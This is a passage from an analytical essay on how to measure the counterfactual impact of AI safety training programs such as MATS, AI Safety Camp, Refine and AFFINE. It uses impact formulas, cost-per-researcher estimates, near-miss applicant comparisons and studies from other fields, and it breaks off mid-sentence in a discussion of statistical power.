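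This alumnus would still not count as a success by Refine's original goal, because Timaeus's research agenda rests on Watanabe's theory and the mathematician Daniel Murfet directed the research. But by any definition that includes field-building, this alumnus is one of the program's clearest successes, and he was still announcing new fellowships in August 2026.

Outcomes for Linsefors, Bricman and Chin are missing from this tally, which is not evidence that they left the field. Depending on what those three have done, between two and five of the five participants worked in the field after the program. Between zero and four went on to have radically different agendas, depending also on whether QACI is judged to be one. Shimi had expected nearly all of them to contribute, but so far that is certain only for a minority.

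Shimi's score was accurate in November 2022, when no participant had a radically different agenda. His statement that the pilot had failed by its own measure is less certain, because one participant may have met that measure soon afterwards. One success among five participants would be a high rate, but it would depend on a single person and on how that person's agenda is interpreted. Refine was also not solely responsible for the later work of participants who were already in the field when they joined.

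Other programs can claim some of the same successes. MATS credits Timaeus to its alumni because Timaeus's executive director, Jesse Hoogland, took part in MATS, so Refine and MATS could both count it. In Clay's dataset, 21.5 percent of fellows had done at least one other fellowship, as had 8 of the 31 PIBBSS fellows. A funder who adds up the placements that several programs report will count many people twice, and should ask for names, or at least for the number of alumni who also attended another program.

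Refine's five outside judges could still help determine its score if someone sent them Leake's work on QACI and anything the other participants have written since. They would be judging four years after the program instead of a few weeks after it.

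## Estimating what would have happened without the program

A placement rate credits a program with every alumnus who works in the field, including those who would have got there without it. This can greatly overstate the program's effect. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, surveyed alumni of AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on a research project with a mentor for a few weeks. Of the 24 who answered, 17 worked in AI safety or had a side project in it, but only four thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. The camp is larger and less theoretical than Refine or AFFINE, but the small theory programs have published nothing as detailed about their counterfactual impact.

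### A formula for counterfactual impact

A participant's counterfactual impact is the research they do after the program, minus the research they would have done without it. Both amounts have to allow for what somebody else would have done in the same job. For one participant,

impact = *q* × *T* × (*v* − *R*) − *p* × *T*₀ × (*v*₀ − *R*)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the person works in the field after the program |
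| *p* | Chance that they would have worked in it without the program |
| *T* | Years of research they do if they enter after the program |
| *T*₀ | Years of research they would have done if they had entered on their own |
| *v* | Value of a year of their research after the program, where an average researcher's year counts as 1 |
| *v*₀ | Value of a year of their research without the program |
| *R* | Value of a year's research by whoever would otherwise have had the job or grant (zero if nobody would) |

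The difference *q* − *p* is the rate at which the program produces added researchers, meaning people who would not otherwise have worked in the field. *T* − *T*₀ is the acceleration, provided the person stops at the same date either way, and *v* − *v*₀ is the improvement in quality. *R* measures replaceability. If *R* equals *v*, the alumnus adds nothing beyond what the next candidate would have done.

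Suppose a program raises someone's chance of entering the field from 40 to 50 percent, gives them ten years of research instead of nine and a half, and raises the value of each year from 0.9 to 1. If nobody else would have done the work, the impact is 5 − 3.42, or about 1.6 research years. Counting placements would credit the program with all 5 years. Of the 1.6 years, 1.0 comes from the higher chance of entering, 0.2 from starting six months sooner, and 0.4 from doing better work.

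Suppose instead that the next candidate would have done work worth 0.6 a year. The impact falls to about 0.9. The gain from entering falls from 1.0 to 0.4 and the gain from starting sooner falls to less than 0.1, but the gain from better work stays at 0.4 because it does not depend on who else was available. Where good candidates are plentiful, improving people who would have been in the field anyway can be worth about as much as bringing in new ones.

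Nobody can observe *p*, *T*₀ or *v*₀. An evaluator has to estimate them by examining participants' histories, asking the participants, or comparing the participants with similar people who did not take part.

### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, which published it in January 2024. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in its community. Sam Holton did the analysis independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment on the report before publication. Holton's example of a typical researcher produced by the camp is Leech. Still, Arb disclosed the conflict of interest, published estimates much less favourable to the camp than its preferred one, and listed the weaknesses of its data.

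Arb used a simple model in which a field's productivity is the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, individual productivity and fit with their projects. The last three have upper limits, while the number of researchers can keep growing. Holton also thought that a camp lasting a few weeks probably could not change the other three for long. Arb therefore tried to estimate how many people the camp had added to the field, which is *q* − *p* in the formula above, and left out acceleration and quality. It assumed that established researchers gained nothing.

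For its main estimate, Arb looked up the careers of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. These camps were all online and had taken place long enough ago for later research to have appeared. Holton found 21 people (20.8 percent) who had published nothing before the camp and had since published on AI or AI safety, not counting their camp project and work that followed from it. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people (7.9 percent) who plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

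Arb's survey of participants from every camp gave different numbers. Of the 249 people surveyed, 24 replied, and four of those (16.7 percent) called the camp pivotal. Another eight said it had nudged them towards safety research but that they were already heading there. If nobody who did not reply joined the field because of the camp, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6 percent. Elsewhere in the report, Arb says five people called the camp pivotal, which would raise the two rates to 20.8 and 2.0 percent.

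Holton considered 7.9 percent the most reasonable figure and settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence. That range is narrow for the data, because even if Holton classified everyone correctly, eight successes among 101 people are consistent with true rates from about 4 to 15 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

Classifying people correctly is the harder problem. People who have published nothing are usually early in their careers, and those who stay in research tend to publish eventually, with or without a camp. Arb acknowledged that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so a sudden start after the camp may not be due to it. Excluding people with research experience only partly solves this, because a determined mathematics graduate with no research experience would pass Holton's stricter test but might have entered the field without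 the camp.

The method can also miss people, such as someone who joined a safety organisation as an engineer and never published, or a researcher with one earlier paper who would have left the field without the camp. So 8 out of 101 could be too low, but it is more likely too high, because the camp recruited among people already interested in the subject.

Holton had expected that virtually all participants were already heading into AI safety before the camp, and was surprised to find several who clearly were not. Lucius Bushnaq, who became a research scientist at the safety organisation Apollo Research and later mentored at AFFINE's seminar, was among those who called the camp pivotal. A few such people may matter more than the average rate, but the evidence that the camp was decisive for them is still largely their own judgment.

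### What an added researcher costs

Holton calculated the cost per added researcher by dividing the camp's annual budget by the number of researchers it adds. The organisers had proposed budgets between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Holton assumed about 100 participants. At a rate of 10 percent, the camp adds ten researchers at $6,000 to $30,000 each, depending on the budget. At 5 percent, it adds five at $12,000 to $60,000 each. Arb's summary reported only the two middle figures, $12,000 to $30,000.

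The four rates that Arb measured give a much wider range than the one it chose.

| Basis for the rate | Rate | Cost with a $60,000 budget | Cost with a $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication after the camp | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,000 |
| Respondents who called the camp pivotal | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| First publication, no earlier research experience | 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
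| Called the camp pivotal, counting silence as "no" | 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

The highest cost is about 65 times the lowest. The budget accounts for a factor of five and the rate for a factor of 13, so finding out who really changed direction would narrow the range more than getting better budget figures. The number of participants matters less. The camp grew from 32 participants in its fourth run to 130 in its ninth, and using 130 instead of 100 would lower every cost by about a quarter. None of the figures includes the unpaid time of participants and their research leads.

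Arb compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. It estimated that the fund paid about $53,000 for someone to spend a year learning to do safety research, and about $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's work. Assuming that creating a new researcher cost about $40,000, Arb tentatively concluded that doing so had slightly more impact than funding a typical project, but thought this depended heavily on one's views about the field.

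The value of producing a new researcher also depends on who pays them afterwards. If a university or government hires them, the charitable funder gets many years of research for the cost of a camp. If they return to the same fund for a grant every year, the camp is only the first expense. Theory alumni are more likely to return because they have few paid posts to move into.

### From researchers to research years

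Researchers differ in how long they work and how good their work is, so the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures a program's benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at their peak, on something as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them). The paper counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist and a professor as ten scientists, and it reduces the value of research by 20 percent for each year of delay. The program's benefit is the number of quality-adjusted research years expected with it, minus the number expected without it.

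In an online discussion of Arb's assessment, Holton used this unit and assumed that each added researcher would do ten quality-adjusted years of research and cost $30,000, which gives 333 years per million dollars. A reader objected that this was far too optimistic. Many camp alumni become engineers, whom the Center counts as a tenth of a scientist, and at a discount of 20 percent a year even an endless career adds up to only five years.

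Holton redid the calculation, discounting ten consecutive years to about 4.5, or 45%. Holton also guessed that half of the added researchers would become scientists and gave the rest no weight, so the estimate fell to 333 × 0.45 ÷ 2, or about 75. Holton added that it should be lower still because newcomers take time to enter the field, and a three-year delay would roughly halve it. These figures also depend on the cost of $30,000 per added researcher. At $6,000, the estimate of 75 becomes 375, and at $60,000 it becomes about 37.

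The Center's own models are just as sensitive to their assumptions. Its estimate for a summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates fell from about 1,000 research years per million dollars to 19 once it allowed for falling productivity, people leaving the field and the discount for delay. Its estimate for undergraduate research stipends fell from 18,000 to 340. Both estimates fell about fiftyfold, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Models of this kind are therefore more useful for ranking similar programs than for estimating what any one of them achieved.

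The discount for delay is especially important for theory programs. The Center for AI Safety defends its 20 percent annual discount by arguing that early researchers can shape a young subfield much more than later ones. At that rate, a year of research today is worth six years of research eight years from now. Someone who thinks that good safety research has to wait for better concepts might instead value research 20 percent more for each year of delay, which would make a year today worth less than a quarter of a year eight years from now. The two valuations differ by a factor of about 26. A seminar whose participants need several years to learn how to approach the core of the problem could look excellent or nearly worthless depending on which rate an evaluator uses.

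An evaluator would also have to decide how relevant agent foundations is compared with adversarial robustness. For one comparison, the Center gave research on trojans (hidden behaviors planted in a model) ten times the weight of adversarial robustness and gave some other machine learning research no weight. Theorists and experimentalists would probably choose very different weights for theory, so the final figure would depend mostly on whose weights were used.

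### What organisers and alumni say would have happened

Most programs rely on someone's opinion of what would have happened without them. After their 2022 fellowship, the PIBBSS organisers wrote that they had had a significant counterfactual impact on 12 of the 20 fellows, because many of these fellows had little or no exposure to AI risk or alignment beforehand. They added that some fellows had changed their research direction or career, taken jobs, or begun helping the field to grow.

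Little earlier exposure is a good sign, since people who have never heard of a field are unlikely to enter it soon. But these fellows had heard enough to apply for a fellowship about AI alignment, so they might have applied to another program instead. The claim also covers both a biologist who now works on alignment full-time and one who understands the problem better but has gone back to biology. Counting all 12 as added researchers would give a rate of 60 percent, nearly eight times Arb's main estimate for AI Safety Camp. PIBBSS did not claim this, but it expected some of the 11 to 15 fellows who had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment to go on contributing.

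MATS asked its alumni about this in a 2024 survey, and 78 percent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This must be a share of those who had published, because 78 percent of all 72 respondents would be 56 people, and only about 49 had published anything. So about 38 people gave one of these answers.

MATS reported the "probably" and "possibly" answers together, although they mean very different things. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they would never have written a paper without the program can honestly answer "possibly", while "probably" means that they think it more likely than not. Suppose that "probably" stands for a 75 percent chance and "possibly" for a 20 percent chance. If all 38 had answered "probably", one would expect about 29 of the 49 to owe their publication to MATS. If all had answered "possibly",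 one would expect about 8. The published figure is consistent with both cases and everything in between. MATS could narrow the range without collecting new data by reporting the two answers separately, and it could ask for a percentage in its next survey.

The survey also asked whether MATS had brought the publication forward. Ten percent said it had done so by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. If the first group gained nine months on average, the second three and a half, and everyone else nothing, the average gain was about six weeks. Another 8 percent said that MATS had made their publication much better. These effects look small next to the 78 percent, but the question covered only publications, and MATS staff describe speeding up careers as the program's main purpose. An alumnus could publish on the same date with or without MATS and still get a research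 job a year sooner because of it.

Some alumni may not have had a clear alternative in mind when they answered. One had organised two conferences on alignment and singular learning theory, the mathematics that Timaeus uses. This person answered that probably no version of the conferences would have happened without MATS, that MATS had brought them forward by less than six months, and that it had brought them forward by more than six months. At most one of these answers can be true of a given conference.

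Questions about concrete alternatives are easier to answer. MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 program what they might have done otherwise and let them choose several answers. In response, 24 percent chose independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 percent chose alignment research with a mentor. Because some may have chosen both, between 24 and 37 percent thought they might have done alignment research that winter anyway, and 21 percent thought they might have worked at a technology company outside the field. A small program could ask this on the application form, before gratitude can affect the answers, and later check what rejected applicants actually did.

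In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined were probably more likely than others to enter the field without MATS, which suggests a high *p* and a strong selection effect. But their answer also shows how much they valued the program, perhaps because nothing else offered them a mentor. It is better evidence about the effect of stipends, since paying someone who would have come anyway does not add a participant. MATS lowered its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after similar feedback from alumni. A theory program that wants to attract people from outside the field should be careful about doing the same, because those people are the least likely to come unpaid.

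Alumni's accounts of how a program helped can also show which term in the formula the program changed. In the 2025 survey, MATS found that 32 of the 123 respondents credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills raise the quality of someone's work, but a better résumé or reference may mainly help them get a job ahead of another candidate. If that candidate was just as good, the field gains little.

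Funders can count these claims twice, as they can placements. One MATS alumnus wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, and AI Safety Camp alumni named Apollo among the projects they had started with people from the camp. Both could be right if the founders needed one program to meet and the other to develop their plans.

### What the camp's rates would mean for AFFINE

For example, an evaluator could apply Arb's range to AFFINE's first seminar. AFFINE budgeted $179,520 for the month, and thirty people took part. At a rate of 5 percent, the seminar would have added 1.5 researchers at about $120,000 each. At 10 percent, it would have added three researchers at about $60,000 each. At Arb's lowest rate, 1.6 percent, it would have added about half a researcher, or over $370,000 per researcher.

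AFFINE looks more expensive than the camp because it spent $6,000 on each participant, against the camp's $600 to $3,000. AFFINE was residential, while the camps that Arb tracked were online. To bring its cost per added researcher down to $30,000, the top of the range in Arb's summary, AFFINE would have to add six researchers from its thirty participants, or 20 percent. That rate is high, but a month of full-time company and discussion might change more careers than a project done from home.

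The camp's rates may not apply to a theory program. Arb counted publications, which AFFINE did not ask for, so AFFINE's alumni could do excellent work and still not meet Arb's test for years. The test would also exclude alumni who went into governance, whom AFFINE now counts as successes.

The programs also drew different participants. AI Safety Camp recruited mostly among people already interested in the field, whereas AFFINE required no understanding of AI safety and told applicants that starting from nothing was fine. Newcomers are less likely to enter the field on their own, so a program has more room to make a difference. But they also have more to learn, and may be less likely to enter even after the program. AFFINE could find out which effect matters more by comparing the careers of its newcomers with those of participants who already knew the field.

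The month may also be only part of the cost of adding a theorist. With the year-long fellowship that AFFINE planned for about ten participants, the total would be $1,616,120. Even if all ten became researchers and none would have done so otherwise, each would cost about $162,000. If half would have entered the field anyway, the cost per added researcher would be about $323,000. With a minimal fellowship, the total would be only $240,000, but there would be so few people that the cost per added researcher would depend on the careers of two or three of them.

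### Who would have done the work otherwise

Arb's rates and the alumni surveys cover only the participants. Another researcher adds to the field's research only if nobody equally good would otherwise have done the same work, and evidence from 2026 suggests that many junior research jobs have several good candidates. MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications for its summer program and made about 120 offers. One estimate from that spring was that AI safety research fellowships would graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people that year.

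Programs also struggle to tell good applicants apart. In three earlier MATS cohorts, information from applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. So the best applicant the program rejected could easily have done as well as the last one it admitted. For a place near the admission line, *R* is probably close to *v*, and the same may be true of the first job after a fellowship.

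MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations had plenty of talented junior candidates but too few senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with money could not grow quickly, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so they hired very selectively and preferred people who needed little supervision. If the number of supervisors fixes the number of jobs, training another junior researcher changes who gets hired but not how many people do.

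A better candidate is still worth *v* − *R* to the employer for each year in the job. The candidate who loses the job may also find other useful work in the field, so the program may still add someone to the field, though in a less sought-after position. The same reasoning applies to grants. If a fund supports its hundred best proposals and an alumnus submits a new one that ranks third, the fund drops the proposal that used to be hundredth. The alumnus's impact is then the difference in value between a very good project and one that barely deserved funding, which can be large.

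A program also uses mentors' time, which a budget listing only food, rooms and staff leaves out. A senior theorist who spends a week at a seminar is not doing research or supervising someone else that week. The retrospective *AFFINE* gives the shortage of good mentors as one reason for having participants teach each other, but it still lists 19 mentors for 30 participants, though some mentors came for only part of the month. If peer teaching works as well as the organisers believe, it is one of the least resource-intensive ways to train more theorists, but otherwise the seminar used the time of many scarce people at once.

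Replaceability should matter less where almost nobody works on a question. If one person develops a definition that nobody else would have looked for, *R* is zero and the full value of the work counts as impact. The Center for AI Safety similarly argues that a newcomer can influence the direction of a field of three researchers far more than that of a field of three hundred. The employers MATS interviewed mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on existing agendas, but MATS thought that training people who set new agendas might be worth more to the field. Most of the technical organisations also expected researchers who create new approaches to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work.

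This argument favors programs like Refine, since a participant who develops a radically different agenda is hard to replace. It is weaker for the PIBBSS and Iliad residency, where someone else might have made the same progress on an established direction a few months later. It doesn't apply to the few paid jobs in theoretical research, because many capable people may want each job, even if each applicant is the only person working on their research question.

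A question may also be unoccupied because people tried it and gave up, or because it does not matter. Then *R* is zero, but *v* is also close to zero, so the impact is tiny. A funder who takes neglect as proof of impact would reward questions for being obscure. Since researchers disagree about which theoretical questions matter, an evaluator who sets *R* to zero only moves the uncertainty into *v*, where it is harder to resolve.

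Without a theory program, participants would often most likely have done another kind of alignment research instead of leaving the field. One MATS alumnus wrote that without the program they would probably have spent some time on agent foundations later. MATS may have moved this person away from theory, and a theory program could likewise move someone away from experiments. The theory program's impact is then the difference in value between the two kinds of work, which could be negative if the person was better suited to experiments. Arb's method would count such a person as an added researcher for whichever program they attended first, if they had never published before.

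An evaluator can learn more about replaceability than about most of the other terms, because other people know part of the answer. When an employer hires an alumnus, the program can ask the employer who the second choice was and whether the job would otherwise have stayed empty. It can ask a funder that supported an alumnus which proposal just missed out. For an alumnus doing theory independently, it can ask two or three researchers who did not teach on the program whether anyone else was working on the same question, and whether they think anyone would have started within the next few years.

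## Comparison groups and small cohorts

The closest evidence of what alumni would have done without a program is the careers of similar applicants who narrowly missed a place. Employers and funders can tell an evaluator who else might have done an alumnus's job, but not what the alumnus would have done otherwise. Every selective program has the names of its near-miss applicants. In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 of the field's talent programs and found that none had published a comparison of its alumni with these applicants or anyone else.

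### The audit

Thomas-Walters had AI tools search the programs' public pages, then checked every figure against the page it came from.

| What the program had published | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants, or random assignment | 0 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
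| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

Few of the 17 programs do theory. PIBBSS is the only small one that does, and theory is only part of its work. MATS offers theory as one of five tracks, alongside empirical research, policy, technical governance and computing infrastructure. The audit did not cover AFFINE, Iliad or Refine, but none of them has published a comparison group either.

Thomas-Walters noticed that the programs with the most money tended to share the fewest details. BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million, stated that 25 percent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define those roles or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs reported that 90 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. AI Safety Camp, which had far less money, was the only program to commission an outside assessment, by Arb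 Research, and publish it in full.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had probably commissioned the assessment because its fundraising was going badly, whereas better-funded programs had little reason to. If Kidd is right, a program's decision to evaluate itself depends more on its funders than on its organisers' honesty. Kidd also thought that analyses by Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, might be better than an independent evaluator's, but applicants and other programs cannot learn from them because they are unpublished.

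### Using the admission line as an experiment

Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff score. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. An applicant with 71 is probably no better than one with 69, especially since experts' early ratings of newcomers are noisy, but only the first attends. If the share who later work in the field jumps at 70, the fellowship is the likely cause, because nothing else about the applicants changes suddenly at that score.

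For each applicant, the evaluator needs the admissions score, that year's cutoff, whether they attended, and what they were doing at a fixed date afterwards. Programs already have all but the last. Thomas-Walters suggested counting the applicants who work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. An evaluator can look for both on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, without a survey. A theory program would also have to count independent research and search forum posts.

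The evaluator then fits one line to the outcomes of the rejected applicants and another to those of the admitted ones:

share in the field = *a* + *b* × *x* + *d* × *A* + *c* × *A* × *x*

Here *x* is the applicant's score minus the cutoff, and *A* is 1 for admitted applicants and 0 for the rest. At the cutoff, where *x* is zero, the formula predicts *a* for people just below and *a* + *d* for people just above, so *d* is the estimated effect of getting in. If the fitted line for rejected applicants reaches 34 percent at the cutoff and the line for admitted applicants starts at 48 percent, the estimated effect is 14 percentage points. Comparing all admitted applicants with all rejected ones would usually give a larger figure, since high scorers are more likely to enter the field anyway. If only 80 percent of the people just above the cutoff take up their places, and nobody below it attends,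 the estimated effect of attending is 14 ÷ 0.8, or 17.5 points.

The method fails if organisers adjust scores near the cutoff, because moving a favourite from 69 to 71 brings back the selection effect that the design is meant to remove. Scores can also hide disagreement. A manager with technical hiring experience warned Thomas-Walters that panel members easily use the same label for different criteria, and that the meanings drift as new people join. The manager suggested a quick check of how far apart two people's scores are on the same applications.

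Many programs do not have a single cutoff. For its summer 2026 program, MATS used a language model to grade applicants to its empirical track. The top 600 or so then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. About 120 people received offers, and MATS put about 63 more on a waiting list. Mentors ranked almost none of the lowest scorers among the 600, so scoring just above that cutoff hardly changed an applicant's chance of a place. An evaluator who compared applicants just above and just below it would find no jump in outcomes even if the program were excellent. The people on the waiting list are a better comparison group, as long as the evaluator compares them with the fellows their own mentor ranked lowest.

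Rejected applicants also try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of roughly 2,200 applicants that summer had applied before. A near-miss in one year may become a fellow the next, or may join a different program in the meantime. If the evaluator drops these people, the comparison group loses its most persistent members and the program looks better than it is. Keeping everyone in the group set by their first decision, and reporting how many near-misses later attended something similar, is safer. The comparison then estimates what a place adds beyond the alternatives applicants actually have, which is what the program's funder needs to know.

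Applicants also have a say in how a program uses their scores, because they supplied their materials for an admission decision, not for a study of their careers. Thomas-Walters advised programs to ask past applicants for consent or to document why the program has a legitimate interest in the data, which is a legal ground under European data protection law. Analysts should work without names and report nothing about individuals. For future rounds, a consent checkbox on the application form would be enough.

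Even a perfect study of this kind estimates the effect only for people at the cutoff. A funder could use it to decide whether a fellowship should admit 70 people instead of 60. It does not measure the program's effect on its strongest participants, so it cannot settle whether the program should exist.

### The argument over measuring programs

Kidd raised several objections, mostly to a more demanding idea from another commenter, who worked in global health. The commenter had suggested that MATS randomly assign places among its best applicants for one round. Kidd answered that mentors choose the fellows. Mentors are volunteers and are scarcer than good applicants, and the best of them want to work only with the most talented people. Kidd thought weaker fellows would waste the mentors' time, and that every cohort mattered because AI as capable as people might be only a few years away. The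 most valuable results, such as new organisations and field-defining research, also take 6 to 18 months to appear after the program.

Thomas-Walters replied that the retrospective design avoids these problems. The organisers have already made the decisions, so no mentor has to take an unwanted fellow and no cohort gets worse. The delay is not a reason to skip the study either, since the outcomes of past cohorts already exist.

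Kidd also said that MATS mainly aims to help people start AI safety careers sooner, rather than to recruit people who would never have entered the field. Thomas-Walters thought this made the study easier. An evaluator can record how many months each applicant took to find a first job in the field and check whether those just above the admission cutoff found one sooner than those just below it. This uses more information than recording only whether each applicant had found a job by 18 months, so it needs fewer people to detect an effect of the same relative size.

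The global health commenter warned that when a program studies its own past data, the organisers could do the analysis privately and publish it only if they liked the result. Thomas-Walters recommended posting the outcome definitions and analysis plan publicly, with a date, before anyone looks at the data. Whoever decides which people "work in AI safety" should also not know which of them attended the program.

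Another objection is that a regression discontinuity leaves out the strongest participants. Someone who had scored hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which trains newcomers to AI safety, said that it ran a cohort of 15 mainly for the best three, who often had more impact than the other twelve combined. The design would compare the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without the program. The program may have added little to their work, even though that work is very valuable, so its effect could be largest near the cutoff.

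Both can be right, depending on how much the program speeds up its best people. Suppose an exceptional researcher's year is worth 20 years of an average researcher's, and a program brings them into the field six months sooner. The gain is 10 research years, whereas raising a borderline applicant's chance of a ten-year career by 20 percentage points gains 2 research years. If the exceptional researcher would have started just as soon anyway, the first gain is zero. Kidd argued that it is usually above zero, because the best applicants would take a job if they had one, and a job pays more than MATS. This argument is stronger for theorists, since there are so few paid posts that even an outstanding theorist may have no better option.

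One reader asked whether programs also help employers by screening candidates, which would make part of the selection effect a real benefit. Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person. Another commenter thought the effort was misplaced because the programs obviously work, and said the money should go to a good manager with a short-term target. But the commenter gave no evidence that the programs work, and AFFINE's organisers believe a short-term target would harm theoretical research.

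The exchange led ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included the response rate and full cost per outcome, and it allowed for alumni who had not answered. ML4Good chose the measures before surveying alumni, though not before the cohorts ran. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good planned one for its next cohort.

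### How other fields have used rejected applicants

From 2003 to 2016, the Health & Society Scholars program of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, gave 193 early-career researchers two years of training across disciplines. Like the theory programs, it aimed to build a young field with an uncertain job market. In *Developing population health scientists*, Realmuto, Daniel and colleagues compared 90 alumni with 115 finalists who had not taken part. Reviewers had scored candidates from one to ten before the final interviews, and the alumni averaged 8.0 and the other finalists 7.9.

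Between 2011 and 2015 the alumni published an average of 15.2 journal articles each, against 10.3 for the finalists. The alumni's average h-index was 5.74, against 3.96 for the finalists. A person's h-index is the largest number *h* such that they have *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The groups did not differ significantly in tenure, grants or leadership positions. To check whether any postdoctoral post would have done as well, the evaluators compared finalists who had taken one elsewhere with those who had not. Both published about as much, so the alumni's advantage probably came from something specific to the program or its selection.

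The study cannot separate those two causes completely. Interviewers chose among the finalists after the scoring and may have noticed promise not reflected in the scores. One of the evaluators had co-directed the program, and the foundation paid for the study. Still, the publication counts came from a database that covers both groups, and coders judged which articles concerned population health without knowing which group had produced them. A theory program could use the same kind of blind coding to judge whether a post is theoretical alignment research.

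Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention*, studied a fellowship at the US National Cancer Institute that takes 10 to 15 people a year. They compared 119 alumni with 85 applicants who were interviewed but did not win a place and trained elsewhere. They found that 52 percent of the alumni and 15 percent of the applicants spent most of their working time on cancer prevention. The alumni's odds of doing so were about six times as high, or five times after adjusting for age, discipline, employer and other differences. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.9 to 13, so even with 204 people the evaluators could not tell whether the effect was modest or very large. Only 59 percent of alumni and 43 percent of applicants had responded.

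Sherrer, Faupel-Badger and colleagues surveyed the fellowship again in *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* (2026) and found a smaller gap between alumni and applicants. Among those who answered the question, 49 percent of 181 alumni and 31 percent of 49 applicants spent most of their time in the field. Counting any work in the field, the shares were 88 and 59 percent. Part of the change may come from who answered, since nearly all the applicants in the new survey had finished training since 2010, while many alumni had finished much earlier.

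The new survey also suggests that the fellowship made a large difference to people outside epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, but little difference to people already in that discipline, which is close to cancer prevention. Compared with applicants outside epidemiology, the odds of working in cancer prevention were about 6 times as high for alumni outside epidemiology, 11 times for applicants in epidemiology, and 9.5 times for alumni in epidemiology. The groups were small, with only 16 applicants in epidemiology, and the estimate for those applicants could be anywhere from 1.7 to 69. PIBBSS could look for the same pattern by comparing fellows from philosophy or biology with those from machine learning.

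Results are much less useful without numbers. The consultancy Mathematica did a study for the National Institutes of Health comparing undergraduates who had won a scholarship for future biomedical researchers with finalists who had not. The summary of Mathematica's *The NIH Undergraduate Scholarship Program* reports "substantially higher rates" for the scholars but gives neither the rates nor the number of students.

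These evaluations all compared similar groups of people. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) did so using a funding cutoff. The main Dutch research funder ranks recent doctoral graduates who apply for an early-career grant of €250,000 and funds everyone above a fixed line. The study compared applicants one or two places above the line with those one or two places below it.

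| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

After eight years the narrow winners had also collected about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, but the researchers found no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or h-index. The conclusion of a near-miss study would therefore have depended on whether it measured careers or research. These two kinds of outcome may also disagree in an evaluation of a theory program.

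Part of the gap arose because rejection discouraged near-misses from applying for the mid-career grant. Those who did apply won 25 percent of the time. If near-misses had applied as often as winners, about 15 percent of them would have won instead of 10, closing 5 points of the 16-point gap. Using the winners' higher success rate instead, the difference in applications accounts for about 8 points. In a similar study of a theory program, fellows may also do better than near-misses partly because rejection hurt the near-misses, since some newcomers give up on AI safety after one rejection. Bol and colleagues suggested telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, and a small program can do this at no cost.

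Researchers who repeated this comparison for 14 grant programs in Europe and North America found a much weaker effect. Among all early-career applicants, 26 percent of winners and 15 percent of losers later won another grant. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, 20 percent of winners and 18 percent of losers did, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the 11-point gap among all applicants was therefore a selection effect. A program that compares its alumni with everyone it rejected would probably also mistake selection for an effect of its training.

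An evaluator can also go wrong by comparing only the people who stayed in the field. *Early-career setback and future career impact* reports that American scientists who narrowly missed a grant later outperformed those who narrowly won one. The researchers who studied the 14 programs found a similar pattern among people who applied again, but attributed it to unsuccessful applicants with strong records being more likely to reapply. An evaluator who compared the research of PIBBSS fellows with that of narrowly rejected applicants who remained in alignment would be using an unusually determined comparison group.

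### What 20 fellows and 20 near-misses can show

Suppose a theory program has 20 fellows and follows 20 near-misses. Eighteen months later, 10 fellows (50 percent) and 6 near-misses (30 percent) are working in the field. A 20-point difference is large, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 points in the near-misses' favor to 50 points in the fellows'. With six near-misses in the field, a standard test of two proportions would find a significant difference only if at least 13 fellows were also in the field.

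Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that is really there. If the true rates are 50 and 30 percent, a study with 20 people in each group finds a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The number needed in each group for 80 percent power is roughly

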